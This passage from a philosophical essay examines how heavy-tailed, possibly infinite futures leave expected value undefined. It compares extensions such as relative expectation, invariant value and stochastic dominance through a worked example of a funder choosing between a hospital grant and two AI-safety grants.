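Here a and b are positive constants (this a is not the tail index). When v is large, b hardly matters and the density falls like |v| to the power −1.5, so the chance of a more extreme outcome falls like |v| to the power −0.5. The tail index is therefore 1/2 on both sides, and the expected value is undefined. Good futures may well be more likely than bad ones, since people generally try to make their descendants happy. That makes the curve taller on the right, but the expected value is still undefined, because 60% of an infinite amount minus 40% of an infinite amount has no defined value.

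The expected total can be infinite even if a funder thinks an exact balance between founding and dying out is too great a coincidence to take seriously. If founding is 1% less likely than dying out, the expected total is only 100 settlement lifetimes. (If it is 10% more likely, the settlements have a 1 in 11 chance of lasting for ever, which introduces infinite outcomes, a problem Wilkinson deliberately leaves aside.) But suppose the funder thinks founding is less likely than dying out by somewhere between 0 and 1%, and spreads probability evenly over that range. The expected total is inversely proportional to the gap, so gaps between 0.1% and 1% add a certain amount to the average, gaps between 0.01% and 0.1% add the same amount again, and so on without end. The average is therefore infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

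### Why a small probability is enough

If a funder finds the settlement model far-fetched and gives it a probability of one in a million, with the rest going to futures that have a finite average value, the expected value is still undefined. One-millionth of an infinite gain is infinite, as is one-millionth of an infinite loss, so their sum is undefined, and adding a finite number does not change that. With a tail index of 1/2, the good futures up to size L contribute an amount roughly proportional to the square root of L. Cutting the model's probability by a factor of a million cuts that contribution by the same factor, but including futures up to a trillion times larger returns it to its original size.

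The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the St Petersburg paradox contagious for the same reason. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game, arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar because no bank is indefinitely large. The reply is that the game still has infinite expected value for a player who assigns any probability above zero to the bank keeping its promise.

A funder can therefore escape the problem only by ruling the model out completely or changing it so that the tails disappear, for example by limiting growth. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows that growth has a limit, and that his model does not need eternal exponential growth. He is right about the balanced case, where the expected number of settlements never rises. But the rare histories that make the average infinite need unlimited room, because the number of settlements in them keeps growing. If there is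 space for only N settlements at a time, the expected total in the balanced case is N settlement lifetimes, which is finite. Current cosmology is a problem for Wilkinson because the expansion that isolates the settlements also puts more and more of the universe beyond their reach. He mentions a speculative way round this, in which our descendants might create and populate new "baby universes".

Correlated extinction would also remove the heavy tail. Some exotic physical event might destroy every settlement at once, however far apart they are. If such an event has a one in a million chance of happening each year, the expected total in the balanced case is about a million settlement-years. Wilkinson answers that we don't know whether physics allows any such event. The probability that it doesn't is surely above zero, and in that case isolation protects the settlements as the model assumes.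 By the contagion argument, that probability is enough to make the overall expected value undefined.

The objection from knowledge is harder to answer. On some theories of evidence, we should assign zero probability to whatever our knowledge excludes. Wilkinson takes this objection seriously for a simpler argument, that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with real lives at stake, because we may know that nobody will. He also allows that a reasonable person might rule out a particular probability distribution over outcomes without ruling out any particular outcome. He thinks the settlement model is safer from this objection, because it would be wildly overconfident to claim to know that life will not survive into the distant future.

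But survival is only the first step in the model. A sceptic can accept that life might last a billion years and still claim to know that the number of settlements cannot grow without limit. The sceptic has to claim to know this, because thinking the model absurdly unlikely is not enough. I doubt many physicists would claim it about every possible universe, but it is much less reckless than claiming to be certain that humanity will die out.

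### What each grant changes

Suppose the value of survival in the three-grant example, previously fixed at V = 10¹⁶, now has tails like those of the Aquila game. The expected value of the world is then undefined whether or not the funder makes a grant. If we can compare options only by the expected value of the whole outcome, we cannot even say that the hospital grant is better than doing nothing. As Wilkinson notes, we could not say that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good, because an undefined quantity does not equal itself.

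The hospital grant can still be evaluated by the difference it makes. In the example, it saves 1,000 lives and has no other effect, so the difference is +1,000 lives however the future goes. The expected difference is therefore 1,000 lives, even though the future has no expected value with or without the grant. The Petrograd game is better than the St Petersburg game by one dollar for the same reason.

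This does not work for the AI grants, because they change the chance of reaching the heavy-tailed future. Either grant makes a difference of +V, −V or zero, so if V has no expected value, neither does the difference. Comparing the campaign with the research grant fails in the same way.

The philosopher Martin Peterson made the same point with two coin games. In the Leningrad game, the player gets a bonus round of the St Petersburg game if the coin first lands heads on the third flip. In the Leningradskij game, the bonus comes if it first lands heads on the second flip, which is twice as likely. The Leningradskij game is obviously better. But when both games are compared on the same flips, it is infinitely better if the first heads comes on the second flip and infinitely worse if it comes on the third, so the expected difference is undefined.

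Either of the two kinds of doubt about a grant's sign can make its expected difference undefined. If every future in which humanity survives is good, and only the size of the good is heavy-tailed, then a grant that could avert a catastrophe but never cause one makes an infinite expected difference. The research grant could do both, so its expected difference is infinity minus infinity, even though it is three times as likely to help as to harm. If the future might be bad, even a grant that can only help people survive has an undefined expected difference, because the value of the future it makes more likely has heavy tails on both the good and bad sides.

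The hospital grant has a clear answer only because the example assumes that it does not affect the risk of catastrophe. A real hospital grant might save someone who goes on to work in AI, or draw money away from safety research. Wilkinson thinks many real choices combine an immediate benefit with some change in the chance or quality of a long future. If the hospital grant shifts the chance of survival by even one in a trillion, the expected difference it makes is undefined as well. Wilkinson proposes a repair that adds up outcomes from the middle of the distribution outwards, but this goes beyond ordinary expected value.

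### If physics limits the future

If the universe is certain to have only a limited amount of usable matter and energy, then no future can be infinitely large and every expected value must exist. But the expected value then depends on what that limit is.

Suppose survival leads to a good future with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. In either case, the chance that its size exceeds v lives is 1/√v, for any v of at least 1, which gives a tail index of 1/2. If we leave out everything larger than a cutoff L, good futures contribute 0.6(√L − 1) and bad ones subtract 0.4(√L − 1). The average value of survival is therefore

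0.2(√L − 1)

With L at 10¹⁶, this is about 20 million lives. Raising L to 10³⁰ multiplies the answer by ten million, and a different cutoff for bad futures can change the answer's sign.

| Largest good future (lives) | Largest bad future (lives) | Average value of survival | Research grant | Campaign grant | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁷ | 40 | 60 | Hospital |
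| 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁸ | Campaign |
| 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁰ | −9 × 10¹³ | −2 × 10⁸ | −3 × 10⁸ | Hospital |

With equal cutoffs, the hospital grant, with its 1,000 lives, ranks first if L is below about 3 × 10¹⁸, and the campaign ranks first if L is above that. A minimum size of one life is unrealistically small. A larger minimum would move this threshold, but the answer would be almost as sensitive to the cutoff, because raising a large cutoff a hundredfold would still multiply the average by about ten.

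The last row of the table is more worrying because its two cutoffs differ only by a factor of three. The average turns negative once the largest bad future is more than about 2.25 times as large as the largest good one, because the square root of 2.25 is 1.5, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. To know whether preventing extinction is good on average, the funder would have to know whether the universe could hold more than about 2.25 times as much misery as happiness. Nobody can estimate either maximum even to within a factor of a thousand.

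Nearly all of the average also comes from futures that will almost certainly not happen. With both cutoffs at 10³⁰, about 90% of each side's contribution comes from futures with more than 10²⁸ lives, which have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ if humanity survives. *Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (2013) describes the same gap between the average and the typical case in populations near the boundary between growth and decline, where "a few extremely rare realizations" control the mean. The average exists, but a funder would learn little from it because it mainly reflects the chosen cutoff.

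If the funder believes there is a limit but does not know what it is, the expected value may still be undefined. The good and bad contributions are finite only if the probability that the limit exceeds v falls faster than 1/√v. Each time v grows a hundredfold, that probability must fall by more than a factor of ten, however large v gets. A funder who leaves even a one in a billion chance that there is no limit does not meet this condition, so the expected value is undefined.

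### De Blanc's theorem

An expected value can also be undefined for reasons unrelated to space settlement, as Peter de Blanc (2007) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He considers an agent that does not know how its environment works and gives some probability to every hypothesis that fits its observations and can be written as a computer program. A common way to do this is to give shorter programs more probability, which formalizes a preference for simple explanations. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed limits.

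The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce huge numbers. In a numbered list of all programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n produces. For any function that a computer can calculate, B(n) is larger at infinitely many values of n. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the hypotheses stay above some positive function that a computer can calculate. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility, good or bad, that is larger in size than one divided by their probability. Each of these adds or subtracts at least 1, much as each possible flip adds a dollar to the expected value of the St Petersburg game, so the sum does not converge.

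Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no ceiling, the expected utility of any plan is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no floor, and a computer can find ever more extreme cases in both directions, the expected utility of every plan is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc calls perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. The assumption does not fit a funder who cares about people's lives whether or not anyone observes them.

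De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including a utility function that does not depend on perceptions, one that no computer can calculate, and a smaller set of hypotheses. He thinks the simplest may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge. Using fewer hypotheses would work only if a funder entirely excluded the ones that prevent convergence, because the proof would still hold if they were a trillion times less likely. This option might still seem more natural to a funder, who has probably never considered most of the hypotheses.

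## Extending expected value to undefined cases

De Blanc prefers a bounded utility function as the remedy, but this gives up *risk neutrality*, in which utility is proportional to value. A funder who wants to stay risk neutral can use expected value wherever it exists and add a rule for prospects that have no expected value. Hájek and Nover reported that the usual principles of consistent choice permit any finite value for the Pasadena game, so these principles allow such a rule.

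Wilkinson tests the proposed rules on five kinds of choice. In each, the long-run future resembles the Aquila game, the heavy-tailed gamble from his settlement model.

- *No change.* Both options give the same prospect, so they should come out equally good.
- *Improving the present.* One option adds a fixed benefit, such as a child's life, to every possible outcome. It should rank higher.
- *Improving the future.* One option makes it likelier that the future will be good if humanity survives. An activist might do this by campaigning for better political institutions that then last. This option should also rank higher.
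- *Reducing extinction risk.* One option raises the chance of survival, and the right ranking depends on whether survival is good on balance.
- *Several changes at once.* The options differ in two or more of these ways. Preparing for pandemics, for example, makes extinction less likely and also spares the survivors some pandemics.

The hospital grant improves the present, and both AI grants reduce extinction risk. Expected value alone cannot rank the options in any of the five cases.

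### Relative expectation

In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed evaluating options in pairs. For each way the world might turn out, we subtract one option's value from the other's, then average the differences. The Altadena game always pays one unit more than the Pasadena game, so its *relative expectation* over the Pasadena game is 1.

Christopher Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory* (2019), points out that this result disappears if each game uses its own coin. Any payoff from one game can then occur alongside any payoff from the other, and the average difference becomes infinity minus infinity. Yet using separate coins does not change the chance of any payoff in either game. Meacham's solution is to ignore which events lead to which outcomes. We line up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare them position by position, the median of one with the median of the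 other, and so on. If v_A(P) is the value that option A has probability P of not exceeding, the relative expectation of A over B is

RE(A, B) = ∫₀¹ [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP

and A is at least as good as B if this is zero or more. When both options have finite expected values, it is simply the difference between them.

Matching outcomes by position removes one of the two doubts about the sign of an AI research grant's value, namely whether the grant will avert a catastrophe or cause one. Suppose every future in which humanity survives is good. The grant's expected difference was still undefined because it could have either effect. But the grant raises the overall chance of survival, so when we line up the outcomes, the world with the grant is at least as good at every position as the world without it. The relative expectation is therefore plus infinity.

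Relative expectation gives the right answers for no change, improving the present and improving the future, but it gives no answer for reducing extinction risk, the aim of most AI risk projects, when the value of survival is uncertain. If the future might be terrible, a higher chance of survival makes the best outcomes better and the worst outcomes worse, each by an infinite amount, so the integral is undefined. The rule also fails for most combinations of changes. Meacham considered it only a mild fault that the rule could not compare the Pasadena game with doing nothing, since the right answer there is not obvious. Wilkinson thinks the fault is serious because people have to choose between projects that affect human survival.

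### Weak expectation

Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) looks to the long run instead. A game has *weak expectation* w if the average payoff from n independent plays is almost certain to be close to w once n is large. In symbols, for any margin ε above zero,

Pr(|average of n plays − w| < ε) → 1 as n → ∞

If a game has an ordinary expected value, the running average of its payoffs over a single endless series of plays eventually settles at that value, which is a stronger guarantee than a weak expectation provides. In the Pasadena game, the running average never settles permanently, because another enormous payoff eventually disturbs it. But after any given large number of plays, the average is very probably close to the natural logarithm of 2, so that is the game's weak expectation.

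Paul Bartha proves in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some games lack even a weak expectation, and the Aquila game is one of them. With its tail index of 1/2, the average of n plays is roughly n times as spread out as a single play. Wilkinson writes that the average would be just as spread out as a single play, which is true of the Cauchy distribution but an understatement here. Weak expectation therefore gives no answer in any of the five cases, including the case of no change.

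*Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander, 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Humanity's future is a single play, so this objection would matter to a funder even if the weak expectation existed.

### Cutting off the extremes

Easwaran made another proposal in 2014. We leave out every outcome larger than n, whether good or bad, take the expected value of the rest, and let n grow. The limit is the *principal value*:

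PV(A) = lim (n → ∞) of the expected value of A, counting only outcomes between −n and n

For the Pasadena game, this adds up the payoffs in order of size, which is also the order of the flips, and again gives the logarithm of 2. Shuffling the bank's cards doesn't change the result, but changing which outcome we label zero can, because we measure the cutoffs from there. Easwaran therefore uses principal values only for prospects with *stable* tails, where adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the principal value.

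Wilkinson's 2022 draft rejected this rule on the ground that the Aquila game is unstable. The published paper correctly reverses that judgement. Stability requires that n times the chance of an outcome larger than n barely changes when we move n by a fixed amount k. With a tail index of 1/2, that product grows like √n, and the difference between √(n + k) and √(n − k) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Wilkinson's own rule cuts by probability instead of size. We leave out the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, and the best outcomes with the same total probability. We then add up what remains, weighted by probability, and let ε shrink to zero. The limit is the *invariant value*:

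IV(A) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of v_A(P) dP

These cutoffs do not depend on where we put zero, so the rule needs no stability condition. Both rules give the Aquila game a value of 0, because the good and bad futures that remain after each cut cancel exactly.

They run into trouble if the future *leans good*, meaning that very large good futures are more likely than equally large bad ones, or *leans bad*, meaning the reverse. If the future leans good, the total grows without limit as the cutoffs move outwards, so every option has a value of plus infinity. Meacham avoids this by lining up the two options' outcomes and applying Easwaran's cutoffs to the differences between them. Wilkinson does the same with his own cutoffs:

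IV*(A, B) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP

The table shows which rules can rank the options when the future leans one way or the other.

| Rule | No change | Improving the present | Improving the future | Reducing extinction risk | Several changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | No | No | No | No |
| Relative expectation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
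| Weak expectation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Principal or invariant value, each option separately | No | No | No | No | No |
| Principal or invariant value, relative form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wilkinson says that even the plain form of principal value can handle all five cases, but it cannot do so if the future leans toward good or bad outcomes, because it cannot distinguish one infinite value from another. If the future is perfectly symmetric, the plain forms can handle three cases: making no change, improving the present, and reducing extinction risk.

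### What happens to the three grants

Suppose again that a surviving world has a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a bad one, with the same tails as before but no upper limit on size. If the chance of survival is s and we cut a probability of ε from each end, the remaining total is

0.2s²/ε − 0.2s

Without a grant, s is 0.9. The research grant raises s by 2 in a million, which adds about 7.2 × 10⁻⁷/ε to the total. The campaign adds about 1.08 × 10⁻⁶/ε. The hospital grant adds 1,000 lives at every position, so it adds almost exactly 1,000 to the total for any small ε.

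If we cut a probability ε of one in a million from each end, the research grant is worth about 0.7 lives and the campaign about 1.1, so the hospital is far ahead. If we cut only one in a trillion, the grant and the campaign are worth about 720,000 and 1.08 million lives. The campaign overtakes the hospital when ε falls to about one in a billion, where we are counting good futures of up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ lives. As ε shrinks further, the advantage of both AI grants over the hospital grows without limit, and the campaign ranks first, then research, then the hospital.

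Both AI grants would still rank above the hospital grant even if it saved a billion people, and so would a grant that raised the chance of survival by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

If we swap the probabilities of good and bad futures, each gain in survival counts as an infinite loss, so the hospital ranks first, followed by doing nothing, then research, then the campaign. If good and bad futures are equally likely, both AI grants are worth zero, and the hospital still ranks first because it saves 1,000 lives.

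Wilkinson accepts that the result for a future that leans good is surprising, but doubts that any faithful extension of expected value could avoid it. A slightly higher chance of such a future is much like a ticket to the St Petersburg game, which a risk-neutral chooser must value above any finite prize. In the 2022 draft he adds that he would doubt that a rule without this implication was really risk neutral. I think he is right, which makes the result as much an objection to risk neutrality as a reason to fund AI safety.

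### Which way does the future lean?

Whether the future leans good or bad depends entirely on the most extreme outcomes, so it may not lean good even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, as Wilkinson thinks. In the example, the future leans bad if bad futures tend to be more than 2.25 times as large as good ones, just as the average turned negative when the cutoffs differed by more than that factor.

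A difference in tail index matters even more. Suppose 99% of futures are good, with a tail index of 0.51, and the other 1% are bad, with a tail index of 0.5. For any size up to about 10²⁰⁰ lives, far more than anyone has reason to expect, a future larger than that size is more likely to be good than bad. Beyond that point it is more likely to be bad, so survival is infinitely bad under relative invariant value.

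Being unsure of the lean does not make the answer more moderate either. If a funder gives a 51% probability to a model that leans good and 49% to its mirror image, the combined future leans good and the AI grants are infinitely valuable. If the percentages are reversed, the grants are infinitely harmful. Two funders who agree almost completely about the probabilities can therefore reach opposite conclusions, with an infinite gap between the values they assign to the same grants.

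### Independence

Relative invariant value also violates the Independence axiom, one of the principles theorists use to justify maximizing an expectation. Under Independence, A is at least as good as B if and only if a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.

The violation occurs in a choice between two policies. Policy A guarantees survival, with a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a bad one. Policy B gives a 40% chance of a good future and a 60% chance of extinction. For small ε, each policy's total is roughly the square of its chance of a good future minus the square of its chance of a bad one, divided by ε. That is 0.20/ε for A and 0.16/ε for B, so A ranks higher. Adding a 50% chance that the future will be bad whichever policy we choose reverses the order, because the totals become −0.40/ε for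 A and −0.21/ε for B.

The original preference for A is already strange, because B would be worth twice as much as A if every future had the same finite size. B's chance of a good future exceeds its chance of a bad one by 0.4, compared with 0.2 for A.

This doesn't affect the ranking of grants that change only the chance of survival, but it can matter for a grant with several effects. Suppose the campaign also concentrates power, which slightly lowers the 60% chance that a surviving world is good. Under relative invariant value, the campaign becomes harmful if that chance falls by more than about 0.67 in a million. If we instead cut off good and bad futures at the same size for each option and then subtract, the threshold is about 0.33 in a million. So if the chance falls by 0.5 in a million, the campaign is infinitely good under relative invariant value but infinitely bad under the cutoff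 method.

Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* replaces the upper limit of a sum or integral with a particular infinite number, ω, so that the second calculation does not reduce every answer to plus or minus infinity. With ω and −ω as the limits in the example, survival is worth 0.2(√ω − 1), so the research grant is worth 4 × 10⁻⁷(√ω − 1) and the campaign 6 × 10⁻⁷(√ω − 1). The ratio is again 2 to 3, as in the original example, and B is worth twice as much as A. Hyperreal sums are linear, like finite ones, so adding the same possibility to both policies does not reverse their order.

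Wilkinson suggests that violating Independence may be a strength of his rule, because he has proved that any decision theory that satisfies the axiom must violate at least one of several other very plausible conditions. Meacham accepts a similarly odd result. Suppose a player of the St Petersburg game must then toss another fair coin to double the winnings or lose them all. The chance of every prize stays the same, except that a 1/2 chance of the smallest prize becomes a 1/2 chance of nothing. When we line up the outcomes, the fair double-or-nothing bet has made the game worse. Meacham replies that such bets are always acceptable in finite cases, but not always in infinite ones.

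### Why cut both ends equally?

We can cut off the extremes in many ways, and the choice can determine the ranking. Suppose we left out three times as much probability at the good end as at the bad end. In the three-grant example, good futures would contribute about 0.12s²/ε and bad ones would subtract 0.16s²/ε. Both AI grants would fall from infinitely good to infinitely bad, even though no one's beliefs about the future had changed.

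Wilkinson defends equal cuts on the grounds that no other way of summing outwards by probability gives the value v to every prospect that is symmetric about v. He argues that someone who finds expected value plausible should be indifferent between such a prospect and getting v for certain. This is a good reason to reject the lopsided cut, but a weaker reason to prefer his rule to cutting at equal sizes, which also gives the symmetric Aquila game a value of zero and can disagree with his rule when a prospect is asymmetric.

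Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, derives the value of symmetric prospects from more basic principles. One of them is that if we replace every good outcome with an equally bad one, and vice versa, the ranking of prospects must reverse. This replacement doesn't change a gamble that is symmetric about zero or a sure outcome of zero. If the gamble were better than zero, it would therefore also be worse than zero. So the two must be equally good, if we can rank them at all.

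Goodsell combines this with Independence and other standard axioms, and proves that they are consistent together. The result supports relative expectation and gives the Pasadena game a value of ln 2. It also shows that the lean matters even without Wilkinson's formula. We can describe the 60/40 future as an 80% chance of a symmetric future and a 20% chance of one that is certain to be good. Independence lets us replace the symmetric part with zero, which leaves a 20% chance of something better than any finite number of lives. By the same reasoning, policy B beats policy A, contrary to Wilkinson's rule. However, this approach assumes that every pair of prospects can be ranked, which someone troubled by undefined expected values may not accept.

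### Futures that remain unranked

*Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) shows that extensions of expected value often give no answer even when the right ranking seems obvious. Wilkinson's own rule fails if the total does not approach any limit, finite or infinite, as the cutoffs move outwards. Meacham describes a variant of the Pasadena game in which the signs of the payoffs change so that the total keeps moving between 1 and 2, and he ranks that game above doing nothing because the total stays positive. This reasoning does not apply if the total keeps crossing zero, which could happen if good futures predominated among those with around 10³⁰ lives, bad ones among those with around 10⁴⁰, good ones again around 10⁵⁰, and so on without end.

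Wilkinson concedes that plausible models of the future might be too wild for his rule, and that if they are, the argument for abandoning risk neutrality applies again. De Blanc's theorem may point to such models, because the gains and losses in his sums need not come in a convenient order. If a funder gave even a tiny probability to such a model, and its extremes were heavier than those of every other model, the rule could not rank the research and campaign grants. The hospital grant would still beat doing nothing, because it adds 1,000 lives at every position.

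## Stochastic dominance

Wilkinson's rule can fail because it still adds good outcomes to bad ones, and the total may never settle. We needed no such sum to see that the hospital grant beats doing nothing, and *stochastic dominance* generalises that position-by-position comparison. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level more likely. In symbols, A dominates B if

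Pr(A ≥ x) ≥ Pr(B ≥ x) for every x, and Pr(A ≥ x) > Pr(B ≥ x) for some x

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) illustrates the definition with a coin toss. A Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket because both have a 1/2 chance of paying at least $1, but only the Tails ticket can pay $2. This holds even though the Tails ticket pays nothing if the coin lands heads.

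Stochastic dominance depends only on the order of the outcomes and their probabilities, so it can compare options that have no expected value. The Altadena game dominates the Pasadena game, even if each is played with its own coin, because each of its payoffs is one unit higher and has the same probability.

### Ranking the three grants

Suppose again that survival is worth V = 10¹⁶ lives and catastrophe is worth 0. The table gives each option's chance of reaching three levels of total value.

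| Option | At least 1,000 | At least 10¹⁶ | At least 10¹⁶ + 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hospital | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Research | 0.900002 | 0.900002 | 0 |
| Campaign | 0.900003 | 0.900003 | 0 |

The campaign dominates the research grant because it gives humanity a better chance of surviving, and neither grant changes anything else about the final outcome. As with expected value, the campaign's greater chance of causing a catastrophe matters only insofar as it lowers humanity's overall chance of surviving.

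This ranking holds even if the value of survival, V, is always positive but so heavy-tailed that its average is infinite. The expected difference that either AI grant makes is then infinity minus infinity, but the campaign still dominates because a better chance of survival means a better chance of reaching every positive level of value. The ranking does depend on the estimated probabilities, and it reverses if the campaign's net effect on the chance of survival is actually smaller than the research grant's.

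Neither the campaign nor the hospital grant dominates the other, even though the campaign has a far higher expected value. The campaign gives a slightly better chance of at least 10¹⁶ lives, but the hospital grant gives a better chance of at least 1,000 and of at least 10¹⁶ + 1,000.

### Why most theories accept dominance

Almost every decision theorist agrees that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option dominates it. One argument for this involves rearranging the outcomes. Suppose the Tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead. It would have the same chance of each payoff, but it would now pay at least as much as the Heads ticket however the coin landed, and sometimes more. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to value the two versions of the Tails ticket differently. So if it would be foolish to turn down the rearranged ticket for the Heads ticket,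 it is also foolish to turn down the original. A similar rearrangement is possible whenever one option dominates another.

Tarsney adds that nobody could reason their way to the dominated option, because for any good result that might attract someone to it, the dominating option is at least as likely to give a result at least that good.

Expected utility theory satisfies stochastic dominance as long as utility rises with value, and so does its best-known rival in philosophy, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people actually gamble, originally allowed violations, which is largely why a revised version that rules them out replaced it. A few philosophers reject dominance for gambles that have no finite expected value. This is a problem here because funders most need the principle for those gambles, though Tarsney finds the philosophers' arguments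 unpersuasive.

Tarsney makes the more controversial claim that rationality requires nothing else, so people may choose any option that no available alternative dominates. This seems far too permissive for choices considered in isolation, since it would let a rescuer prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving a thousand. Tarsney replies that nobody faces such a choice in isolation, because the rest of the world also contains value, and nobody knows how much.

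### How background uncertainty creates dominance

*Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about value in the world that the present choice does not affect, such as the value of the lives of past people and animals, and of any beings on distant planets. If we care about the total value of the world, each option's outcome is this unknown background value plus whatever the option adds.

Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives and a 1/2 chance of causing one death. Without a background, neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other. With a background, a win lifts total value to a given level if the background falls short of that level by no more than two lives, and a loss drops total value below the level if the background exceeds it by less than one life. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching the level if the background is more likely to be within two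 lives below it than within one life above it.

If the background is spread widely and smoothly, the wider strip contains more probability wherever we place the level, so the gamble dominates doing nothing. This holds whenever the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives.

Tarsney's first theorem extends this to any two options with finitely many possible effects. One option dominates the other if the expected gain from choosing it, divided by the expected loss, exceeds the largest factor by which the background's density changes over the range of possible effects. When the background is very wide, that factor is close to 1, so almost any advantage in expected value is enough. Tarsney measures width by the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the interquartile range is ten times the range of possible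 effects, the factor is about 1.15 for a background with exponential tails and 1.22 for one shaped like the Cauchy distribution.

The tails must be at least as heavy as exponential ones. A normal distribution does not meet this condition, however wide it is, because its density falls by ever larger factors further from the mean. Far enough down the lower tail, the interval one life wide just above a given level contains more probability than the interval two lives wide just below it.

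The second theorem limits what a large prize can achieve. In Tarsney's example, the background has exponential tails and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving many people. The table shows how large the smaller chance must be. Tarsney gives the first two rows, and the same formula gives the third.

| Lives saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for a positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
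|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.0030 |

When the prize is two lives, the gamble needs almost the same chance of success for dominance as for a positive expected value. With a prize of 2,000 lives, dominance requires twelve times the chance that a positive expected value does. Increasing the prize further barely lowers the chance that dominance requires. A prize helps only by raising the world's total value above a given level when the background value falls short of it. A prize of 2,000 lives already does this in almost every such case, so a prize a thousand times larger would hardly do it more often.

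Stochastic dominance protects people from a swindle philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. A large enough promise will always persuade a victim who maximizes expected value, unless the promise becomes less believable as fast as it grows. Under stochastic dominance, once the chance that the stranger is honest falls below a certain threshold, no promise is large enough to make refusing irrational.

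### Should distant lives affect the choice?

It seems odd that a funder's duties on Earth could depend on how many beings live in other galaxies. Tarsney answers this objection with the case of Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years, and either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will also give him a random number of years, happy if positive and miserable if negative. The distribution is centred on zero and has exponential tails with a scale of 10,000 years.

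The safe option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, since the box might take them away. It gives a 50% chance of at least that many, while the gamble gives about 50.2%. The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it is better "across the board," as *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* explains. Tarsney argues that someone who cares about total welfare is in Methuselah's position, with the rest of the universe as the box.

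Tarsney's first theorem shows that any long shot with a higher expected value than a sure gain dominates it under some background. If the background doesn't affect which option is better, the long shot must also be better without any background. People who still think the background is irrelevant are therefore committed to expected value maximization, including its fanatical conclusions. Petra Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* discusses arguments of this kind from dominance to fanaticism, and also the inconsistency between dominance and a stronger principle that unaffected things are irrelevant.

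The alternative is to give up dominance. A contributor to *introduction to expected value fanaticism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, would remove what the options have in common and apply a non-fanatical rule to the remaining differences. The contributor admits that this violates dominance over outcomes but does not consider that decisive. It is a serious drawback, because the funder would sometimes have to choose an option that is less likely than another to reach any given level of value.

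### How likely must a long shot be?

Tarsney derives a rule of thumb for choosing between a sure gain and a small chance of an astronomical one. The long shot dominates if its probability is greater than roughly

sure gain ÷ interquartile range of the background

The estimate is usually right to within a factor of about two. If the sure gain is ten lives and the background has a range of 10⁹ lives, the long shot needs a probability of about 10⁻⁸.

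Suppose the background in the three-grant example has a range of 10¹¹ lives, close to the number of humans ever born. The threshold for beating the hospital grant's 1,000 lives is then also about 10⁻⁸. The campaign's net change of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is about 300 times that threshold, so if survival is always good, the campaign dominates the hospital grant. The research grant, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, dominates it too.

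To see why, take the level of value the world reaches if humanity survives and the background is at its median. The hospital grant lifts the world to that level only if humanity survives and the background is at most 1,000 lives below its median. With exponential tails, that chance is about six in a billion. The campaign raises the chance of reaching the same level by 1.5 in a million, which is half its net change, because the background is at or above its median half the time. The campaign also gives a higher chance than the grant of reaching any other level.

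The comparison depends on how much survival probability the donor gives up for each life saved, and hardly at all on the size of the grant. If a donor gives a thousandth as much, and both the lives saved and the change in risk shrink in proportion, the result is the same. A grant that raised the chance of survival by only 10⁻¹⁰ would not dominate the hospital grant, however large V was. But under relative invariant value, even a gain of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ ranks above the hospital grant if the future leans good.

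Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that the background's range must be at least about 10⁹ lives and may be far larger. More than 10²¹ vertebrates may have lived on Earth, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. The rest of the universe adds much more uncertainty. At a range of 10⁹, the threshold for beating the hospital grant is about one in a million, and both AI grants still narrowly exceed it.

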